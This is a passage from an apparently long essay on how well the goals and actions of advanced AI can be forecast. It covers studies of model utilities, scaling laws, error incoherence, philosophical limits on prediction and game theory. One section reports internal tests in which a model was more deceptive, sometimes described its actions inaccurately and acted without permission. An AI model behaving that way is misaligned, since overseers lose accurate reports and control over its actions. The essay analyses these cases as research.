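Here $\Phi$ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If the average utility is 1 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

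Utilities can't describe preferences that run in a circle, such as preferring a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog, and a dog to a parrot. If a model made every comparison by coin toss, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form circles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. In larger models, the value placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities still fail to predict a large share of choices.

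The team also trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. This shows that the model contains information about its likely answers, but not that it uses that information to choose.

Some of the results would have been hard to discover by asking directly. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring one country's people when asked. A forecaster who relied on its direct answers would therefore expect different choices from one who relied on the comparisons.

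The stability of these preferences is less clear. In two OpenAI models, the utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or put them after long passages of computer code. But when a model had no clear preference, it often gave the same letter whichever option came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when forced to choose. Their method averages the results from both orders, so a model that always answers "A" is counted as evenly split between the two options. That is a reasonable way to treat indifference, but the average can't show whether the model was indifferent or had no settled response to the outcomes.

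In another experiment, they told Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta, to answer as various American politicians. The utilities it produced as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between Sanders and Donald Trump was only 0.13. A short instruction was enough to replace one set of preferences with another. Consistent answers may therefore reveal the preferences of a character that the model is playing, and a forecaster would need to know whether that character would stay the same when the instructions changed. This doesn't prove that the model has no values of its own, since a person can also imitate a politician without losing hers.

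### Knowing how a mind was made

Knowing how a mind was made can reveal its goal if somebody wrote the goal into it, as programmers do when they define a win for a chess program. It reveals less when the mind was produced by a process that selects for results. Evolution favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. Someone who knew only how natural selection works might have predicted that people would enjoy sex, but probably not that they would invent contraception.

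Language models resemble evolved minds in this respect. Developers choose the training text and a measure of error, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error. The result is remarkably regular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, describe the general pattern, known as a neural scaling law, as

$$L(N) \propto N^{-\alpha}$$

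where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of $q$, its loss on that word is $-\ln q$, and $L$ is the average over many words. Developers estimate the exponent $\alpha$ from models they have already trained. If it were 0.1, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters would have a loss 21% lower.

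Scaling laws are the closest thing in AI to the half-life of radium, because a developer can use them to predict a large model's loss before building it, without tracking any single parameter. But they only summarise past results and, unlike the laws of motion, don't follow from anything more basic that would guarantee they hold in new conditions.

A scaling law also predicts only an average error, which contains almost no information about goals. Suppose one word in every billion decides whether a model agrees to be shut down, and the correct word is "yes". One model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and another gives it 10%. Their losses on that word differ by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, so their average losses differ by only 2.2 billionths. A scaling law could predict both averages almost perfectly without showing that the models would usually do opposite things. Developers also train most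 models further after the models have learned to predict text, which can change how they behave.

The training data may be a better guide to a model's goals than the loss. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because developers train them on much of the same text. They also found that further training can change the utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles from US census data and trained a small model on 10,196 questions to match the assembly's choices. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that weren't covered in training.

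If people built a superintelligence from human writing, these findings would give forecasters a better first guess about its goals than the orthogonality thesis, which allows almost any goal. The guess would be much less reliable for a mind that had rewritten itself many times, and useless for one that arose on another planet.

### Wrong goals and random errors

When a system does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or simply making mistakes. Hägele and colleagues tried to measure the difference by running a model on the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

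$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the results are scattered. Suppose a machine should heat a room to 20°C. If it always heats the room to 22°C, its squared error is 4 and comes entirely from bias. If it heats the room to 18°C half the time and 22°C the other half, the average is correct and the squared error, still 4, comes entirely from variance. Only the first machine behaves as if its goal were the wrong temperature. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

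The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also markedly more incoherent, though about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

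The effect of a model's size was less consistent. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

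Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, goal-based prediction would be less reliable, because a forecaster could know a mind's goal and still not know where a long series of actions would end. Averaging can help. When the team combined the answers from several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number combined. But a mind acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

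An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's technical meaning of "incoherence" gets confused with the ordinary one. The paper measures incoherence as the share of error due to variance, so a broken machine that gives the same wrong answer every time has none. If the squared bias of the machine in the heating example falls from 4 to 0.01 and its variance falls from 4 to 0.09, its total error falls from 8 to 0.1, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 90%. The machine then counts as more incoherent even though it is far easier to predict.

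The choice of tasks limits the conclusion further. Bias can be measured only against a correct answer, so most of the experiments used questions and programming problems that have one. Hägele and colleagues believe that the models' training objectives matched these tasks well. They acknowledge that if developers trained a system towards the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate its errors as it became more capable. Their results are therefore little evidence of how a superintelligence that had learned the wrong goal would behave.

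### Steady capability and uneven conduct

AI systems' capabilities have been much easier to forecast than their behaviour. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In data from 1 September 2026, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Thirteen models set records in that time, and none of their scores is much more than 2 points from a straight line. The line reaches 170 when extended to 1 January 2027, and Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that a record-setting model released then would score between 166 and 176.

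Even this trend isn't a law of nature. Before reasoning models, the record rose by only about 6 points a year. Extending that earlier trend to June 2026 would have given a score of about 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162. The earlier trend held until developers found a better method, and no one could have predicted from the trend alone when they would find it.

A model's behaviour doesn't necessarily improve as it becomes more capable. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within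 scope and authorisation". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

The evidence comes from one model, which can't establish a trend, and the reports rely on the company's own account of its tests. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. But although OpenAI had chosen the model's training and could inspect every parameter, it still had to run the model to find out how it would behave.

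The tests also don't show what the model's goal is. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did might have the goal of finishing the task regardless of the consequences, might have the goal of getting approval for finishing it, or might have learned the rules about permission badly. All three explanations fit the reported behaviour, but they lead to different predictions about what a more capable successor would do if it could finish the task without anyone finding out.

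### From present models to superintelligences

Experiments on present models can disprove general claims about minds. Mazeika and colleagues' results count against the idea that a system can have consistent preferences only if somebody programs them in, and the behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the idea that more capable systems always behave better. Using such experiments to predict what a particular superintelligence will want is much harder.

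The models tested in these experiments soon fall behind the best current systems. On Epoch AI's index, the most capable models in Mazeika and colleagues' main list score about 131, and the most capable model Hägele and colleagues tested scores about 146. The highest score in the September 2026 data is 162. Preferences became more consistent between small models and GPT-4o, and that trend may have continued in later models, or developers' later training may have changed the preferences. A superintelligence would be even further from the tested models, and nobody can say by how many points.

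More testing can reduce the uncertainty about familiar situations. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 cases of the same kind. But a mind that made a million such decisions a day could still misbehave nearly 300 times a day. The estimate also doesn't cover decisions unlike those in the tests, and a superintelligence's most important decisions might all be unlike them. For example, researchers can ask a current model what it would do with a star, but they can't observe it making that decision with a real one.

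## When a prediction reaches the mind it is about

Publishing the date of an eclipse doesn't affect the Moon, but a mind may read a forecast about itself and do something else. Even if a forecaster had tested a superintelligence thoroughly and identified its goal correctly, her forecast might be right only as long as she didn't publish it.

### A box with two lights

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Anyone predicting which light will flash has to enter the prediction into the box first, and the box then flashes the other light. The box is a counterpredictive device, meaning a machine or agent that does the opposite of any prediction it is shown. An electrician could build one from two buttons and some crossed wires.

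Let 1 stand for green and 0 for red. If $P$ is the prediction and $A$ is the light that flashes, the wiring ensures that

$$A = 1 - P$$

and the prediction is correct only if $A = P$. Both equations hold only when $P$ is one-half, and the box has no button for that.

Suppose a Laplacean intelligence in a deterministic world has to use the box. Its prediction seems bound to be right, because it knows the laws and the state that determine which light will flash. But if the box works, the prediction must be wrong. Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability.

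A predictor can fail even when it knows what will happen. Rummens and Cuypers, who revived the discussion in 2010, imagine a predictor that enters a default answer, say red, whenever it can't find a correct one. The light will then be green, and anyone who knows about the default can work this out, including the predictor. It could tell a bystander the right answer, but entering that answer into the box would turn the light red.

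Rummens and Cuypers compare this predictor with an observer outside the universe. The earlier state of the world, $U_0$, fixes both the prediction and the light:

$$P = g(U_0) \qquad A = h(U_0)$$

The outside observer makes a separate prediction, $P^*$, which affects nothing, so she can always set $P^* = A$. The embedded predictor needs $P = A$, but the world has already fixed both quantities. They may match, as they would if the box always flashed the predicted colour, but determinism doesn't guarantee it. No real forecaster is outside the universe, but many are close enough for practical purposes. An astronomer, for example, can ignore the effect of her calculations on Jupiter's orbit.

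### From Popper to a race between calculators

Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics contains events that no predictor inside the world could foresee. Part of his argument used Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of arithmetic leaves some questions undecided. Popper suggested that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a question of this kind about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better computer could refuse all such questions by printing an error message, which would be easy to predict.

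In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) considers a person who wants to prove a predictor wrong. He points out that people can reveal a prediction without announcing it. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver shows that he expects an accident, and the driver may then take more care. Similarly, engineers who cut a superintelligence's network connection would reveal that they expected it to copy itself elsewhere.

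Scriven thought that even a secret prediction could fail. Suppose someone choosing between tea and coffee knows everything the predictor knows. If that information implied that she would have tea, she could work this out and have coffee instead. So the information either implies something false or doesn't settle what she will drink. Giving the predictor more facts doesn't help if the chooser learns them too.

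She also has to want to surprise the predictor enough. In Scriven's formula, each option $i$ is worth $\bar{u}_i$ to her if the predictor expects it, and surprising the predictor is worth a further $u$. She will defy every prediction only if

$$u > \max \bar{u}_i - \min \bar{u}_i$$

Suppose tea is worth 5 to her and coffee 3. She will defy every prediction only if surprising the predictor is worth more than 2 to her. If it is worth 1, anyone who tells her that she will have tea will be right.

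A person determined to defy predictions can't defy every possible one. If she must choose tea or coffee, and one forecaster predicts tea while another predicts coffee, one of them will be right. Scriven notes that a person with n options can prove at most n − 1 forecasters wrong.

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) found an unstated assumption in Scriven's argument about secret predictions, which is that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including the chooser's own calculations, and the chooser has to reproduce the predictor's. Suppose each needs an hour more computing time than the other has. A predictor with 10 hours beats a chooser with 5, and a chooser with 12 hours beats a predictor with 10. They can't both finish, because each would need more time than the other.

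Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is some possible chooser it can't predict, but they deny that this makes any chooser unpredictable to every predictor. Their objection succeeds, and it suggests that secrecy would do little to protect people's forecasts from a superintelligence with far more computing power. But it doesn't help anyone give Ismael's box a correct prediction, because even a very fast predictor has to enter its prediction before the box responds.

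### What an embedded predictor can't find out

Ismael's own solution is that determinism never implied that a perfect embedded predictor could exist. She argues that a complete description of the world must include the clause "and nothing else", but a predictor inside the world can collect facts forever without establishing that there are no more.

Because no signal travels faster than light, a predictor can't gather all the information it needs in advance. Suppose that at noon it forecasts which light on a nearby box will flash at one o'clock, starting from the state of the world exactly a year before noon. By noon, signals sent at that starting moment can have reached the predictor from at most one light-year away. During the next hour, signals from up to one light-hour farther out can reach the box, and the predictor knows nothing about that outer shell of space when it makes its forecast.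 If it waits until half past twelve, it still lacks half an hour's worth of signals, and it has them all only when the light flashes.

In relativity, if two events are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other, observers can disagree about which came first without any of them being mistaken. Ismael therefore denies that the events in the shell have already happened and the predictor just hasn't learned of them. She concludes that, for an embedded predictor, information about the total state of the world is information from the future.

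This explains why no embedded predictor can be certain of its forecasts, but the uncertainty rarely matters for a box with two lights. In nearly any hour, nothing that arrives from beyond Jupiter will change the wiring. A bystander who ignores the shell will therefore almost always be right about the light, while the predictor that has to use the buttons will still be wrong every time.

Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* raises two related objections. Some imaginary worlds might be small enough to explore completely, such as a version of the Game of Life with labelled edges. And a predictor doesn't need to know that it has found everything. It could stop looking and guess correctly that nothing is left. It would then have the correct state and the correct laws, yet the box would still defeat it.

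### Whether the box reveals anything about laws

Dorst illustrates the puzzle with two colleagues. Avi has guessed the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe at some past moment. Trey plans to use her guess to calculate what a light box will do, then enter the result into the box. If he calculates correctly and the box works, her guess must be wrong, even if she changes it after hearing about his plan. Dorst finds it mysterious that Trey's plans should count against a guess about the distant past.

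Dorst explains it with Humeanism, the view that laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens and don't make it happen. Avi's guess and the light that flashes are then among the events the laws summarise. Dorst compares Avi to someone who has to guess which melody a pianist is playing, but must answer by playing a note on the same piano. The note becomes part of the melody and can make the guess wrong. Ismael defended a solution of this kind in 2016, before proposing the one based on missing information.

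Dorst says that this explanation works only if the future doesn't exist yet, because otherwise the summary would already be complete when Avi made her guess. He acknowledges that one version of this view, on which only the present exists, seems to conflict with some of the best physical theories.

Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, thinks there is nothing deep to explain. He imagines asking someone to predict whether the last domino in a falling row will fall. She has to answer by putting a heavy block into one of two slots, but the slot that means "it will fall" is right behind the last domino, where the block will hold it up. Without the word "predict", the task is to prop up a domino and have it fall, so nobody would conclude from her failure that dominoes are unpredictable.

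Syrakos is right about the dominoes, and a similar answer works for Avi. In a deterministic universe, the past already settles what she will guess and whether Trey will carry out his plan. Some possible pasts lead to a correct guess and others lead to Trey's success, but none leads to both. Trey's plan doesn't have to affect her guess backward in time. Dorst would object that this only restates the impossibility. But it does remove the appearance that the future is interfering with the past, so the paradox gives us little reason to adopt Dorst's view of laws.

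A preprint by Takács draws a much stronger conclusion, that the paradox makes scientific determinism contradict itself. This conclusion confuses the box with the predictor. The box is deterministic, and the contradiction comes only from assuming a predictor that is always right even when it has to tell the box its prediction.

### Forecasts that stay true when people hear them

Most people are less inclined than the box to defy a prediction. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (in *The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon (in a separate paper) used a theorem from topology to argue that a public forecast can be correct even when it changes what people do.

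Suppose that 40% of citizens always vote and 10% never do. The other half stay at home if they hear that turnout will be high, because they think their vote won't matter. Each has a personal threshold, and these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. If a pollster announces a turnout of $x$ and everyone believes it, the actual turnout is

$$f(x) = 0.4 + 0.5(1 - x) = 0.9 - 0.5x$$

| Announced turnout | Actual turnout |
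|---|---|
| 70% | 55% |
| 55% | 62.5% |
| 62.5% | 58.75% |
| 60% | 60% |

A forecast of 60% is a fixed point, meaning that turnout is 60% when people respond to it. If the response has no sudden jumps, at least one fixed point always exists. Actual turnout can't be below the forecast at $x = 0$ or above it at $x = 1$, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Simon used, extends this to forecasts made up of several numbers.

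The light box has no fixed point because its response jumps. A forecast of 0 produces 1, and a forecast of 1 produces 0. Announcing a probability doesn't help if the box flashes green whenever the announced chance of green is 50% or less, and red otherwise. But the forecaster could succeed if the response changed gradually with the forecast. For example, Scriven suggests that if a predictor says someone will do something $r$% of the time, she can prove him wrong by doing it $(100 - r)$% of the time, but this fails when $r$ is 50.

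Each voter in the example switches as abruptly as the box, since she either votes or doesn't. Total turnout changes smoothly only because the voters have different thresholds. Critics of Simon's proof objected to treating such quantities as continuous, but in an electorate of a million people with different thresholds, some forecast will be correct to within about one vote. With a single superintelligence, there are no other minds with different thresholds to smooth out the total. A million copies of one mind might not help either, because if they all had the same threshold, they would all switch together, and there might be no correct forecast to announce.

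Even if a fixed point exists, the pollster may not be able to find it, because that requires knowing how people will respond. In more realistic settings, there may be no fixed point. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, there may be no statistically correct public predictions except those that use only a very narrow class of data.

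There can also be too many fixed points. Suppose that 10% of a bank's customers withdraw their money if they expect fewer than half to do so, and 90% withdraw it if they expect more. If customers trusted a forecaster, a forecast of either 10% or 90% would come true, so the forecaster could choose whether to cause a run on the bank. Ismael describes a purer case, in which someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display. Any answer it displays is correct, so it can choose one for its effects. If people trusted a superintelligence's forecasts, they might not be able to tell from its perfect record whether it was predicting events or deciding them.

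### What no program can always work out

Dorst points out that the halting problem has the same structure as the light box. Suppose somebody wrote a program $H$ that could always determine whether another program would eventually stop. A programmer could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to check whether that program would stop when run on its own text. If $H$ outputs yes, $D$ runs forever, and if $H$ outputs no, $D$ stops. When the programmer runs $D$ on its own text, $H$'s output about $D$ is wrong, so $H$ can't exist.

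Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs compute, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a zero. We can take any program, hide its output, and make it print a zero when it finishes. The new program prints a zero exactly when the original one stops, so a procedure that could always predict the zero would solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof about AI safety works the same way, with harm to people in place of the zero.

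The proof is valid, but it concerns what a program will *ever* do. Syrakos imagines researchers who simulate an immortal man to find out whether he will ever say the word "abibliophobia". If he hasn't said it after 1,000 years, he might still say it in year 1,001, and if he never says it, the researchers may never find out. But Syrakos points out that anyone can find a program's state after a trillion steps by running it for that long. Similarly, given a superintelligence's program and everything it will encounter, someone could in principle compute whether it will do harm in the next ten years, though perhaps not in time to use the answer.

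The halting proof also assumes unlimited memory, which no physical mind has. A machine with $n$ bits of memory and no input from outside can be in only $2^n$ states. After that many steps, it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so in principle we can find out whether it halts by running it that long. With 10 bits, this takes at most 1,024 steps. With 300 bits, it could take 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, and a computer running at Lloyd's limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second would need about 10³² years, which makes brute force hopeless.

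Despite these theorems, many particular programs are easy to judge, such as the ones that run reliable calculators. Engineers can also make any program stop by adding a counter that switches it off after a trillion steps. And the theorems don't rule out a safety test that sometimes returns "don't know". Such a test could approve only designs it can prove safe, but it might then reject every design capable enough to be useful.

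So the proof doesn't rule out establishing what one particular superintelligence will do. The harder problems in doing so may be defining harm precisely and describing the world in which the machine will act, and the proof assumes both are solved.

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert published limits on inference that apply to any device that answers questions about the world it is part of, however powerful the device and whatever the world's laws. The basic idea appears in one of Ismael's examples, in which someone asks a machine whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Displaying "no" would make the correct answer "yes", and displaying "yes" would make it "no", so the machine is wrong either way. Wolpert also showed that two devices can't both have an unlimited ability to predict each other. For example, if the first has to display the same answer as the second, and the second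 has to display the opposite of the first, they can't both succeed. These results show that every device has some question it can't answer correctly, but not that such questions are common or important.

### Processes without a shortcut

Even when a question has a computable answer, there may be no quick way to reach it. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than the process itself takes. The Moon's motion is reducible, because astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse without following the Moon through every orbit.

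A shortcut may be available to one forecaster and not another. If you start with 2 and repeatedly square the number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, you get 4, 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again. The results repeat every four steps, so the hundredth must be 9. Now suppose we replace 77, which is 7 × 11, with the product of two prime numbers hundreds of digits long. Someone who knows the two primes can find the trillionth result almost at once, but someone who knows only their product has no known practical way, on an ordinary computer, to find it without doing the squarings. Similarly, a superintelligence might have shortcuts for predicting people that people don't have for predicting it.

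A process can have a predictable result even when its steps are irreducible. A forecaster who has checked that a sorting program is correct knows that it will put a million names in alphabetical order, but she would have to do much of the sorting herself to predict each of the roughly 20 million comparisons.

Seth Lloyd uses the lack of shortcuts to explain why people feel free. He argues that finding out what you will decide takes, in general, at least as much work as deciding. Ismael replies that a shortcut wouldn't make much difference. If someone had a quick and accurate simulation of her own decision, she could look at the result and do the opposite. A process that can defy a prediction in this way is counterpredictive. It may be easy to predict as long as the prediction stays secret, unlike an irreducible process, which is hard to predict even in secret.

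### Minds and simple machines

None of these limits requires a mind.

| Limit | A simple system that has it | When a forecast can still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The system defies announced forecasts | A box with two buttons and two lights | The forecast stays secret, or the response has a fixed point |
| Some influences haven't arrived yet | A stone | The missing influences are too weak to matter |
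| No general test for what programs will do | A short program with unlimited memory | The question covers a fixed time, or one well-understood program |
| A device can't answer some questions about itself | Anything that displays "yes" or "no" | A different device answers |
| There is no shortcut | A rule for squaring numbers | The forecaster runs it faster, or needs only the result |

Minds can respond to more kinds of forecast than the light box can. The box reacts only to its two buttons. A person can recognise a prediction in a newspaper, a locked door or an insurance agent's refusal, and sometimes she can work it out without any of these. A superintelligence could presumably do this far more often.

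A mind can also decide whether to defy a forecast. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who hears a forecast that he will help his neighbour mend a shed and sees no reason not to. He might refuse if he learned that the forecaster was trying to manipulate him. To predict his response, a forecaster has to know what he cares about, which isn't necessary with the box.

Scriven's inequality suggests that a forecast of a mind's choice is most likely to remain true after disclosure when the mind strongly prefers the predicted option. Even a slight wish to surprise someone can change its choice if it is nearly indifferent between two options, but if one matters much more to it, it would have to value surprise very highly to choose the other. Telling Kasparov that he will beat Mr G gives him no reason to lose. But if someone announced his next move in front of Mr G, he might well play a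 different one, because Mr G could now prepare for it.

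## What can be predicted when several superintelligences predict one another

If Mr G can prepare for the move Kasparov has announced, Kasparov will expect this and choose another, and Mr G can allow for that too. When minds forecast each other, what each does depends on what it expects the others to do. So a forecaster who knows every mind's goals and abilities may still not know what will happen. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show how much she can predict.

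### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each turn a penny to heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The matcher wins a dollar from the mismatcher if the pennies match and loses a dollar if they don't. The matcher would copy any choice it foresaw the other player making, while the mismatcher would do the opposite, like a counterpredictive device, but in order to win the dollar. If we predict any definite pair of choices, one of the players would do better by switching.

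Suppose instead that the mismatcher plays heads with probability $q$. The matcher's average winnings are then

$$\text{heads: } q - (1-q) = 2q - 1 \qquad \text{tails: } 1 - 2q$$

If $q$ is more than one-half, the matcher should always play heads, but then the mismatcher could win every game by playing tails. If $q$ is less than one-half, the same argument holds with heads and tails swapped. The matcher has no reason to prefer either side only when $q$ is exactly one-half, and the same reasoning shows that the matcher should also play heads with probability one-half. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. When both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, so their pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

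A forecaster who knows this can be almost certain that between 4,800 and 5,200 of the next 10,000 games will end in a match, but she can't predict any single game better than chance. If the players based their random choices on the decay of radium atoms, then on the usual reading of quantum mechanics even a Laplacean intelligence couldn't predict a single move.

Now change one payoff. In the table, the matcher's payoff comes first.

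| | Mismatcher plays heads | Mismatcher plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Matcher plays tails | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If the 8 were a 2, this would be ordinary matching pennies with different stakes. With the 8, the matcher is indifferent between heads and tails when

$$8q + (1-q) = q + 2(1-q)$$

which gives $q = 1/8$. The mismatcher's payoffs haven't changed, so the matcher still has to play heads half the time to keep the mismatcher indifferent. Raising the matcher's prize therefore changes only the mismatcher's behaviour. The players both choose heads in just one game in 16, and the matcher's average payoff rises only from 1.5 to 1.875, although the prize is four times as large.

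Real players often don't behave like this. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), the economist Joshua Foster gave the game to six language models and compared them with people in an earlier experiment. In the matcher's role, 96% of the people went for the big prize, and the models did the same in 95 to 99.7% of their replies when they reasoned before answering. Every reply Foster sampled from Google's Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium and then gave a reason for picking one option anyway.

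The models also had trouble choosing randomly even when told the right probabilities. Asked to pick one letter with a probability of one-third and another with two-thirds, Gemma 4 always picked the likelier letter. A random-number generator cut the models' average error on such tasks from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, but in the game several models often ignored it. Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied earlier replies could earn about 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that wording also matters, since a nearly identical version of the game made models much less likely to consider the equilibrium and made their choices erratic.

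These models are easier to predict than ideal players, but that is only weak evidence that superintelligences would be too. A rival would take advantage of any predictable habit, so a superintelligence that met capable rivals would have a strong reason to get rid of such habits.

### When the players don't know each other's payoffs

The half-and-half forecast assumes that each player knows what the other wants. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) replace the dollars with snacks. For example, the mismatcher buys the matcher an ice cream cone if both choose heads and a milkshake if both choose tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack. They play once a day and can learn about each other only from past moves.

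If the matcher confidently predicts tails, it will play tails. But a mismatcher that predicts well will expect this and play heads, so the matcher's prediction will be wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a strictly rational player does that only when its options look exactly equally good. Suppose past moves lead the mismatcher to expect heads with probability 0.127. It will randomise only if its tastes happen to satisfy

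$$0.127\,u(\text{buy cone}) + 0.873\,u(\text{eat chips}) = 0.127\,u(\text{drink coke}) + 0.873\,u(\text{buy shake})$$

where $u$ is the value it places on each result. Tastes can vary continuously, but at any point in the game the past moves allow only a limited number of predictions, so the chance of an exact tie is zero. In every round, at least one player is therefore predicting badly. Foster and Young prove that in some games like this one, a player will never learn to predict the other, even if both plan ahead and whatever method they use to learn.

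An outside observer may predict the game better than the players do. If each player responds to how often the other has chosen heads so far, their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. The observer could then predict those frequencies while the players continued to misjudge each other's next move.

The theorem may not apply to superintelligences. It assumes that a player never randomises if one option is even slightly better, but a mind willing to accept tiny losses could randomise anyway. It also assumes that the players learn only from each other's moves, whereas a superintelligence might study how its rival was built.

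*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that can predict each other consistently. Each agent begins by giving some probability to every computable universe, including universes that contain the agent itself and others like it. Players can learn to predict each other if they start by giving some probability, however small, to what the others will actually do. These agents meet that condition, which is known as a "grain of truth". The construction shows that mutual prediction isn't contradictory, but not that real superintelligences would achieve it, because it relies on a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that no ordinary computer could fully reproduce.

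### More than one equilibrium

Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two superintelligences want to exchange star maps, and each must choose format A or format B. The maps are useless unless both choose the same one. One finds A more convenient, and the other finds B more convenient.

| | Second mind adopts A | Second mind adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| First mind adopts A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
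| First mind adopts B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both adopting A is one equilibrium, and both adopting B is another. In a third, each adopts its own favourite two-thirds of the time. Their formats then match only four times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3, less than it would get if both adopted the other's favourite.

The forecaster knows both goals exactly, and both minds reason perfectly, but she still can't tell which equilibrium they will reach. She would need another fact, such as which format they used last time or whether one format stands out to both of them. If the first mind can publicly commit to A before the second chooses, the second will adopt A too, and the forecaster can easily predict the outcome.

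Repeating a game can create many more equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. When they play once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the forecast is that both will defect.

Suppose now that after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and that each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Cooperating is worthwhile if

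$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least one-half. Always defecting is still an equilibrium too, and so are some lopsided arrangements. One player might cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, so that they average 1.5 and 4. The exploited player will put up with this if $\delta$ is high enough and the alternative is permanent mutual defection, which is worth only 1 a round.

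The folk theorem generalises this. If players care enough about the future, they can sustain any average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. Patience makes more arrangements stable, so a patient superintelligence could be harder to forecast in such games than an impatient one.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that players can cooperate in a single round if each submits a program that can read the other's code. The simplest cooperating program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based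 cooperative equilibrium* (2022), other researchers had described the same program as early as 1984.

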